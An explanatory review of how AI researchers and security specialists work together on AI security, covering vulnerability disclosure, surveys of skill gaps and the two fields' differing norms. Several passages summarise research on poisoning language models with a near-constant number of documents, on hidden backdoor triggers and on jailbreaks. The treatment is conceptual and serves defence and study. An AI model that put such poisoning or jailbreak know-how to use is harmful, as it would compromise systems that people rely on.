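# Collaboration between AI researchers and cybersecurity specialists on AI security

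## The two communities and the work they share

Machine-learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data, share the work of AI security with cybersecurity specialists, who look for weaknesses in computers, repair them and try to keep attackers out. Governments, companies and universities now run joint programmes for the two groups. People in those programmes use "AI security" to mean both protecting AI systems from attackers and using AI to protect other software. NIST, the US standards institute, listed these separately in its December 2025 draft Cyber AI Profile, along with a third heading for defending against attackers who use AI.

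Data poisoning is one problem the first job has to deal with. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters were trained on text that included malicious documents. It found that 250 such documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text. Such research belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. It starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. In these experiments, the attacker can add documents to the training data.

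In the second job, AI is the tool. Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent, a language model that plans and runs its own steps. It searches code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner forbids. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in this field, Big Sleep was reporting previously unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024. A cyber reasoning system is a program that both finds and repairs flaws, with no human help while it runs.

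Some people use the phrase more narrowly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, objects that discussion has shifted from whether the systems released by leading AI laboratories can withstand attack to protecting the laboratories themselves from hostile states. Both problems belong to the first job, but they require different expertise.

### How the communities formed

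According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), machine learning became a community of its own in 1981, when it held its first international workshop. It took its way of settling arguments from speech recognition and machine translation, where Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted what they called the Common Task Framework in the 1980s. Every team worked on the same problem and was measured in the same way. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the framework as an answer to the complaint that researchers in the field valued theories more than performance. In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers could now train a program on one part of a dataset, test it on the rest, and rank it against everybody else's.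 A shared test of this kind is called a benchmark, and beating the best earlier score became what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. Researchers usually publish the winning method openly, often with its code.

Cybersecurity developed in response to attackers. On 2 November 1988, a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. Later that month, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened in Pittsburgh at DARPA's direction to coordinate the response to such incidents. Within a few years of this, DARPA also gave AI research a scoring system. Hackers built their own institutions too, including DEF CON, their best-known conference, which first met in Las Vegas in 1993. Many companies now pay outsiders for valid reports through bug bounty programmes, and Mosk (2026),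 in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024.

Security researchers learned to delay publishing attacks because criminals could use them, whereas machine-learning researchers publish at once. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, noticed the contrast early and urged AI researchers to learn "from and with" the security community. One of their main recommendations was red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Five years later, in a passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Security Risks of AI*, Jim Dempsey reported that a workshop at Stanford and Georgetown had reached much the same view. The workshop's report recommended treating AI security as part of cybersecurity and warned companies against giving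 the work to their existing security teams without further training.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw in ordinary software passes through several hands before anyone is safer.

A specialist may find a flaw by reading the code, or the search may be automated. Fuzzing, the standard automated method, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. Language models can now also analyze code and suggest where it might break.

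Someone then confirms that the reported flaw is real. Automated tools produce many false alarms, so human experts long handled proof and repair, as Lbath and colleagues explain. The usual proof is an input or procedure that triggers the flaw on demand. The true-positive rate is the share of checked reports that describe a real flaw.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder next reports the flaw privately to whoever owns the code, and publishes it only after a repair or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. CERT/CC has taken part in this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. If an owner never answers, the US cybersecurity agency CISA may publish the flaw under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, whether or not a repair exists. Some finders, including criminals and intelligence services, don't report flaws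 because they want to use them.

The people who receive a report triage it, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious before anyone works on a repair. In a company, paid staff do this. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the work falls to a maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after the project and accepts or writes its repairs. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places validation after the report and assigns it to the owner or a coordinator, so a finder who sends unchecked guesses leaves the checking to someone else. The two sides can negotiate how to divide the work. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes one such agreement. An engineer scanned packages written in PHP, a language that many websites run on, and prepared ways to reproduce each failure, and the maintainers offered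 to judge for themselves which findings were security flaws, which were plain bugs and which were neither.

If the maintainer accepts the report, the next step is a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the flaw. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Around this time the flaw usually receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each published software flaw its own number, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw.

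A patch protects users only once they install it. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, and in demonstrations AI systems have turned public patches into working attacks within hours.

Flaws in AI systems fit this sequence less well. Nobody can repair a poisoned model by changing a line of code, and the workshop that Dempsey described found in 2023 that people who discovered weaknesses in AI systems rarely shared what they found. The arithmetic below therefore applies much better to the second job than to the first.

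### From findings to fixes

The path from discovery to patch can be written as one line:

flaws fixed = findings × share that are real × share of those reported × share of those patched

In an invented example, half of all findings are real, finders report 80% of the real ones, and the software's maintainers can patch at most 200 flaws a year.

| Findings in a year | Real | Reported | Patched | Share of reports patched | Left waiting |
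|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 3,800 |

Going from 100 findings to 1,000 raises the number of fixes fivefold, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds none. The extra findings all end up in the queue, so the last share in the formula falls from 50% to 5%.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the same idea as a queue. At any moment, the rate of repair equals the backlog of known flaws or the capacity to fix them, whichever is smaller. Dividing capacity by the normal rate of incoming valid reports gives a critical speed-up, beyond which faster discovery only lengthens the queue. In the first row of the table, the critical speed-up is 200 ÷ 40, or 5. The results come from simulation, so they show how such a queue behaves but don't measure the length of any real one.

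Repair capacity can also fall as reports increase, since the people who fix flaws are often the people who read the reports. For example, a project with 1,000 maintainer-hours a year can handle 200 valid reports if each takes one hour to read and four more to fix. If it receives 600 and the maintainers read every one, they have 400 hours left, enough for 100 fixes, half as many as before. False reports also take time away from repairs, which is one reason the true-positive rate matters so much to maintainers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes judging AI-assisted work on open-source code by "accepted fixes per maintainer-hour consumed", which by this arithmetic is a better measure than the number of findings.

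The terms of the formula therefore affect one another. A finder who sees a long queue may hold reports back, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the AI company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can absorb. This lowers the share reported to protect the share patched. A collaboration could improve any of the terms, but the gain depends on which one is limiting the total. AI researchers might supply more findings, and security specialists might weed out the false ones or write the patches.

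### The need for a comparison

If a joint programme finds 500 flaws and gets 300 of them fixed, the evidence on collaboration has to show how many of those 300 someone would have found and fixed without the programme. A tally of flaws alone cannot show this.

The growth of the public CVE catalogue is hard to attribute to AI or to the partnerships around it. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder, though this is a minimum because most records list no tool at all. The number of different people and teams credited with finding a flaw also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders. Capable tools had spread well beyond any organised programme, so counts would probably have risen without one.

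Publication habits also affect the count. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with British, Dutch, Japanese and other US bodies, advises companies to publish CVE records even for flaws that their own staff discover. A company that starts following this advice will appear to have more flaws, even if its software and its skill at searching have not changed. Mosk makes the general point that the number of disclosures is not the number of flaws that exist, which nobody can observe. If a company's own staff begin finding more flaws, outside bounty hunters may also search elsewhere, and the company's gain then overstates the amount of new searching.

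It is harder to say how often two people find the same flaw. One estimate, made before AI systems searched code at scale, is that other people find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. If that rate held steady, more than half of such flaws would escape everyone else for ten years, and a programme that found one would deserve nearly all the credit. If the rate were 50%, the programme would often find a flaw only months before someone else did, which is a smaller achievement but can still matter a great deal when the next finder is a criminal.

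Many maintainers now believe that when someone finds a flaw with a language model, others are likely to find it too. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes and answers a message from Jeremy Stanley, who was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw found this way. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went further and adopted immediate disclosure for reports that seem to come from AI. GNOME (2026), a project that makes desktop software for Linux, thought that extreme and cut its own period of secrecy from 90 days to 30. At least one striking case supports the maintainers' view. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed secrecy ended. But one case does not show how often this happens, and the policies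 rest more on maintainers' suspicions than on measurements.

A comparison case can avoid some of these problems. It might be a similar group of companies outside the programme, the same team before it joined, or a contest in which the organisers planted the flaws and so know how many there are. Mosk uses the first kind. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gave selected American firms early access to a powerful AI model for defensive work, and Mosk compares them mainly with Chinese technology firms excluded by Anthropic's terms. This controls for anything that affected both groups alike, such as the spread of ordinary AI tools. The comparison is weaker because Anthropic chose the firms and China has its own disclosure rules. A more important limit for the study of collaboration is that the selected firms received both a better model and a place in a joint programme,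 so comparing them with firms that received neither cannot establish which of the two caused any difference.

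## What surveys and interviews show about the gap in skills

Pairing AI researchers with security specialists makes most sense if each group lacks something the other has. Microsoft staff gathered some of the first evidence on this for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). At each of 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in some places one person did both jobs.

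All 28 organisations interviewed agreed that the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protecting their systems, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, but its table gives 22 of 25.) Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers.

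The security staff also had a gap in their knowledge. Many assumed that TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, free toolkits commonly used to build models, already resisted attacks on models. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that analysts were reasoning from ordinary software, where libraries from Google or Facebook have usually been heavily tested for security. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider also expected the provider to protect them against these attacks.

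The sample included no start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. Of the 28 organisations, 22 were in finance, healthcare, government or other fields that take security seriously. Organisations elsewhere probably knew even less.

### What AI developers knew

Most later studies covered only the AI side. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) used an online questionnaire of 25 questions, first tested on 41 professionals and 32 students. It described four attacks in plain words so that respondents could recognize them without knowing their names. The attacks included poisoning, evasion (altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output) and inversion (reconstructing training data from the trained model).

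*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, a review by Appel (2025), reports that 24% of respondents had heard of none of the four, even with the descriptions. Almost two thirds nevertheless rated security as important or very important. Awareness rose with years of work in machine learning, but Boenisch and colleagues found no link with academic education or field of occupation. Later papers report different numbers of participants, with 83 in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and 72 in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026).

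A questionnaire can show whether someone recognises an attack, but not how they think it works. So for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to draw their systems on a shared whiteboard and mark where an attacker might strike. The interviewers then described several attacks and asked participants to mark these in a different colour.

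The interviewees knew machine learning well, scoring 6.6 out of 8 on a quiz where guessing would have earned about 2.7. But they often moved from discussing attacks on models to discussing ordinary computer security. One began with evasion and ended by asking which keys the attacker would need. Another heard "backdoor" and drew an arrow to software packages that might contain malicious code, although the interviewers meant a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the model through its training data. A third thought poisoning would require getting through Google's cloud defences, although an attacker could do it with data that any user may upload.

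Someone who thinks an attacker must break in first will rely on passwords and access controls, which do little against a customer who sends harmful data through the normal interface. Thirteen of the 15 interviewees mentioned an ordinary security defence. Eight mentioned something that would make an attack on the model harder, such as retraining it, but they had often adopted it for other reasons and did not think of it as a defence. Academic researchers also misunderstood how companies use models, since their papers mostly studied single models while these companies often ran several inside a larger system.

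Two multinational companies turned the interviewers down after internal risk assessments, so the findings apply to small firms only.

### Why defences went unused

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for obstacles other than a lack of knowledge, which a training course might fix. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. They didn't mention security in the job advertisement because they didn't want to attract people who already cared about it.

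Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence against it in place. Only one had tested a model against a deliberate attacker before release, and none monitored for such attacks afterwards. Their employers demanded accuracy and on-time delivery, and their compulsory security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across adversarial machine learning at university. Each could describe at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in any detail.

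Even a well-informed developer would have faced some obstacles. Defences take time and can make a model less accurate. One participant, who worked for a bank, said that the security staff would have to adapt because the bank would not accept the loss of accuracy. Another, a defence contractor, thought a company would need three or four very expensive specialists. One interviewee said of the firm's security team, "we live in two different sets of worlds". Interviewees also disagreed about who was responsible, naming the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company.

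Microsoft had faced a similar separation in ordinary software. As Siva Kumar and colleagues recount, in January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This led to a permanent set of secure-development practices. Reported flaws then fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor, Windows Vista. The drop is encouraging for anyone who wants to bring the two groups together, though other things about Windows also changed between the two versions.

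*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, which surveyed 139 practitioners, suggests that motivation matters as well as knowledge. The number of defences an organisation had in place depended on whether it had encountered threats or expected to become a target. On this evidence, a security specialist who joined an AI team could supply expertise but might still struggle to get permission to use it.

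The developers may have been right not to worry, because harmful attacks on models may simply have been rare. Seven of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and only one described a substantial number of attacks, by criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems to commit fraud. Mink and colleagues reply with real cases, including attackers who fooled the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate victims. They add that it is hard to judge how rare attacks are when so few people look for them. None of their own interviewees monitored for attacks, so those interviewees could not tell whether attacks were rare.

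### Security training and concern about attacks

The evidence in a February 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues doesn't support the conclusion that security specialists are warier of attacks on models than AI developers are. The study surveyed 12 professionals and reported that those with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no such difference.

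The 12 participants were recruited through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for Carnegie Mellon alumni. Nine had work experience in security and ten had it in machine learning, so at least seven had both, and few could represent either field alone.

Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to look for links between traits. The test holds a table's row and column totals fixed and calculates how likely each possible set of cell counts would be if the two traits were unrelated. The p-value is the combined probability of the observed table and all other tables that are no more likely. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a link.

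The published calculations leave out the second step. They give the probability of the one observed table, which is nearly always small because there are so many possible tables, and then treat that number as though it were the total. Completing the test on the tables in the paper's appendix gives very different results:

| Background | Published value | Link reported | p-value from the full test |
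|---|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | No | 1.00 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | No | 0.43 |
| Security education | 0.035 | Yes | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | No | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | Yes | 0.73 |

None of the six results reaches the threshold. The strongest published result, 0.001 for privacy education, also contains an arithmetic error, since the formula printed above it gives 0.18.

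Even if these numbers were meaningful, they would suggest the opposite of the headline. One of the seven people with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without. In the table that matches the published figure for machine-learning education, three of the four people with such an education gave the same answer, compared with one of the other eight. The answers also record opinions about relevance, not concern, and someone can think security is highly relevant to machine learning without worrying about it.

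Even with correct arithmetic, the sample would have been too small to give reliable results. If five of six security people had been worried and only one of the six others, the full test would still have given a p-value of 0.08, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. Running several tests also makes false positives more likely. With six independent tests at that level and no real links, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will appear significant. Kakkad and colleagues accept that 12 people, many from one university, cannot represent the industry.

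Five participants in the survey said they had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects. Some wanted companies to hire security experts, and many wanted technical training for machine-learning engineers. One suggested "purple teaming", in which the people who attack a system and the people who defend it work together.

### Student hacking exercises

Kakkad and colleagues also watched 15 Carnegie Mellon students attempt two capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden code called the flag. The students had 15 minutes for each. Ten specialised in information security and two in artificial intelligence, and 14 had done such exercises before.

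The first exercise taught students how a model learns from its users. They had to type in sentences until a simple classifier was at least 80% confident in each of six product categories, and 12 of the 15 succeeded. The second exercise was a poisoning attack on a bakery's chatbot that learned from what customers typed. None of the students managed to make it misclassify orders for one kind of biscuit by feeding it misleading text.

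The security students may have struggled to attack the model partly because they were unfamiliar with such attacks. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from earlier capture-the-flag exercises, but only one had learned any adversarial machine learning that way. Almost half also found the time too short, and some needed a while to get used to the interface. No group of machine-learning students tried the same task, so it is unclear whether the result reflects a gap in skills or a hard puzzle. After the exercise, more of the students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, but this change in opinion is little evidence of their ability.

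### Security staff and machine learning

Few studies look at working security staff, and most of those are not about the skills gap. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports 25 interviews with people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. Its table of comparable earlier work lists six studies, of which only two cover generative AI, each inside a single organisation. The researchers interviewed only people who had experience with language models, which suits a study of how people use these tools but excludes the staff who know least about them.

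Workforce surveys are far larger. SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) draws on 947 respondents around the world. It reports that skills gaps clearly overtook staff shortages as the bigger problem for the first time in the survey's three years. In the previous year's edition, 52% of security leaders said that the number of people was not the real issue. SANS sells training, including a course in machine learning for security staff, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

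Poremba (2025) reports that AI entered the top five security skills in an earlier survey of about 16,000 people by ISC2, a membership body for security professionals. At that time, fewer than half the respondents had built generative AI into their tools. In SANS's separate 2026 survey on AI, the share of security and IT professionals who actively used AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats rose from 45% to 63%, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026). Some of that increase may come from inexperienced users and some from wider use, since people who don't use a tool have little chance to see it fail.

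Other industry surveys suggest that many security staff do not know their new tools well. Generative AI now plays a role in 77% of organisations' sets of security products, according to a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance thinks that unfamiliarity with the different types of AI may be holding some practitioners back. Respondents put "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures" near the top of their list of obstacles, but they could have chosen this answer either because they lacked the tools or because they didn't understand them. Fortinet, which sells security products, reported in 2026 that IT professionals lack the proficiency to use AI for defence, but according to IT-Online, it also found that defenders are using AI-powered tools effectively.

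These surveys do not show whether the gap that Siva Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 has closed, because the surveys cover the use of AI as a security tool, while the earlier interviews covered attacks on models. An analyst may use a chatbot every day and still believe that PyTorch protects the models people build with it.

### What people say and what they can do

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. People can reliably report some things, such as whether their company has anyone responsible for the security of its models or whether they have ever tested a model against an attacker, but they judge their own ability less reliably.

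Bieringer and colleagues collected self-ratings and also interviewed participants, so they could compare what people claimed to know with what they understood. One participant claimed considerable knowledge of attacks on models but seemed to think that poisoning was a problem only for neural networks. Another claimed no knowledge but correctly explained how a stranger could copy the company's model by submitting 100,000 images and training on the results. Mink and colleagues also checked understanding with follow-up questions, and found that some interviewees had confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, a similarly named method for producing realistic images.

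Boenisch and colleagues describe earlier studies in which computer-science students who knew secure practices did not reliably write secure programs. The students used security measures much more often when the researchers explicitly asked for them.

Watching people work is a better way to assess their skills than surveying them. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026) observed teams that used AI in capture-the-flag contests and found that the best teams were not simply those with the strongest security background. Participants who were good at prompting a model and refining its answers step by step could often make up for gaps in their security knowledge. Some security experts did worse than their knowledge would suggest, because they could not get useful guidance from the AI or check its output. These experts would have scored highly on a survey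 of their security skills, and probably correctly, but their scores would not have predicted how they performed.

Getting good answers from a language model takes different skills from designing one or understanding how an attacker might corrupt it, so the finding does not mean that machine-learning researchers would do well in such a contest. Surveys of "AI skills" often do not distinguish between these abilities.

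### The skills each side lacks

Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022), in *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge*, described a job that would combine the two. An "AI/ML security worker" would need the usual equipment of an AI engineer, including programming, statistical learning and the ability to evaluate data, and would also have to think like an attacker and a defender. The standard US list of cybersecurity jobs did not include such a role when they wrote. The studies above give a more specific idea of what each existing group would have to learn:

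| Group | Missing skill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Telling an attack on a model from an ordinary break-in | Interviewees answered questions about evasion and poisoning with keys and cloud defences (Bieringer and colleagues) |
| AI developers | Writing an accurate threat model | One developer offered a model to outside users but thought that evasion required access to the company's internal systems (Mink and colleagues) |
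| AI developers | Testing for attacks and monitoring for them | One of 21 tested a model; none monitored (Mink and colleagues) |
| AI developers | Choosing a defence that fits the attack | Some thought general security measures would be enough (Mink and colleagues) |
| Security staff | Knowing what standard AI toolkits protect against | Many analysts assumed the toolkits were already secure (Siva Kumar and colleagues) |
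| Security staff | Detecting and responding to attacks on models | Most security engineers could not do this in 2020 (Siva Kumar and colleagues) |
| Security staff | Directing an AI system and checking its output | Some experts performed worse when they could not do this (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*) |

The evidence is uneven. In the interviews behind the rows on AI developers, several people described the same difficulties, but the samples were small (15 and 21 people). Two of the three rows on security staff are based on interviews from 2020, before language models became everyday tools.

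Nearly all of the table also concerns protecting AI systems. A machine-learning researcher who uses AI to find flaws in other people's software must instead be able to prove that a suspected flaw is real and write a patch that a maintainer will accept. The interviewers asked AI developers about threats to their own models, so the answers give little idea of how many developers could do either.

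## What papers and disclosure rules show about differing norms

A team with expertise in both AI and security still has to agree on which attacks are realistic, what would prove that an attack works, when to publish it and when the problem is resolved. Papers and disclosure rules from the two fields show that AI researchers and security specialists have tended to answer these questions differently.

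### What counts as an attacker

Papers on adversarial machine learning describe attackers by how much of the model they can see. A white-box attacker can look inside the model, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read the outputs. A white-box attacker can calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the model's answer, and use them to find a tiny change that causes a mistake.

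In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use much simpler methods than computing gradients. The six researchers, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

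In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Academic papers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, which favors the winning team's attack, but a criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's.

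Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Real defences also mix more methods than the ones these papers study. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods, and deep learning was useful mainly in the last layer.

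The phishing evidence is incomplete because the company supplied only pages that its detector was unsure about, which would exclude any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that attackers never use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection systems but cites their paper as its source.

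Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the access that attackers have in academic papers with the access that companies give in practice. They listed what six widely studied attacks require and asked 271 people who worked with AI whether an outsider could get it. Of the respondents, 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the results, and 25.1% gave them no access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

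The researchers also compared the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that respondents allowed:

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
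| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access, since most evasion papers fall in a query range that few companies use. But comparing row by row exaggerates the gap, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Adding up the lower rows shows that at least 24% of respondents allowed enough queries for such an attack.

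The mismatch looks larger for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but at most 10.7% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. That low share is less reassuring now that 250 documents have been shown to be enough to compromise a large language model. In addition, 48.1% of respondents adapted someone else's model, which gives an attacker another way in.

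The survey measured access in mid-2023. It left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its figures don't describe the chatbots anyone can now query.

Even basic terms can mislead a joint team. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and another in which it does not, so two people could agree to run a white-box test with different attackers in mind.

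### What counts as proof

Machine-learning researchers usually support their claims with averages. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reports that the field usually calls a model "robust" if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of test items that an attacker has altered. But a security specialist needs only one working attack to show that a system is insecure.

The same system can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose a spam filter catches 95% of altered messages, which may be the best result so far. If a spammer tries 50 alterations, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

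Averages have also misled the researchers who rely on them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that a focus on improving target metrics led the field to many defences that seemed to work, most of which later tests showed to be flawed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, think language models have made the problem worse, partly because what counts as a failure is less clearly defined. It is easy to tell when a model has mislabelled a picture of a cat, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

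One successful attack is weaker evidence of a flaw in a language model than in ordinary software, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Five cited poor reproducibility as a reason to reject some reports about AI. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A convincing report of a flaw in a model therefore needs a working example and a count of how often it works, which draws on the practices of both security specialists and AI researchers.

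### When to publish

Machine-learning researchers tend to publish their work immediately, sometimes including the code for an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found that code had been released for half of the papers they reviewed. They wanted more researchers to release code so that others could catch mistakes. A security specialist might see the same code as a working attack on a product that people still use.

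Publishing a paper about a flaw does not guarantee that the people running affected systems will hear about it. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* finds no clear line of communication between the academics who study flaws in learning algorithms and the staff who run systems that use them. Reporting a flaw privately can fail too. Piao and colleagues describe a group of researchers who told several companies that a single invisible character could mislead their language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

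Coordinated disclosure makes less sense when no full repair exists. In its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) asks people who report security flaws not to publicise them until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", but it sets no deadline. If a company applied the same rule to a model weakness it could never fully remove, the finder might have to stay silent indefinitely.

Someone who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. A flaw in one AI system often exists in others with similar training data or a similar design, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), which describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. The finder might then have to warn several competitors at once and trust all of them to keep it secret.

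Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, suggest "disclosure datasets" to address some of these problems. Companies would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. AI developers would then have time to adjust their systems and could use the inputs to strengthen the next version. Until a batch came out, though, other companies would not know about the attacks in it.

### What counts as fixed

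After patching ordinary software, a programmer can rerun the input that caused the failure and check that it no longer does. A company can run the same check after retraining a model, but an attacker may succeed again by rewording the request.

Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of the Stanford and Georgetown workshop, that retraining a model to fix a flaw may be expensive or impossible and can make the model worse at its normal work. A flaw may also disappear without anyone fixing it if a company keeps updating its model with new data. They expect companies to leave more systems running with known flaws and to concentrate on limiting the damage.

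Altered images are the best-known example. In more than a decade of study, researchers have made little progress in making image classifiers resist them, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Google gives a similar reason for excluding some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from its reward programme, writing in its policy that preventing them fully "may be completely infeasible".

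Security specialists also live with flaws they cannot remove. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure but entrenched system that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers block the known attacks on these and add other layers of protection. Even when a patch exists, an organisation may decide it isn't worth installing. At DEF CON in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a CISA official told security leaders to prepare their bosses for the idea that "not patching something, ever, is an option". AI models therefore differ from ordinary software in degree, because unfixable flaws are close to the rule in models rather than an exception.

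### Why flaw catalogues fit models badly

*Mind the Gap* lists seven ways in which flaws in AI systems differ from those that the CVE catalogue was built for.

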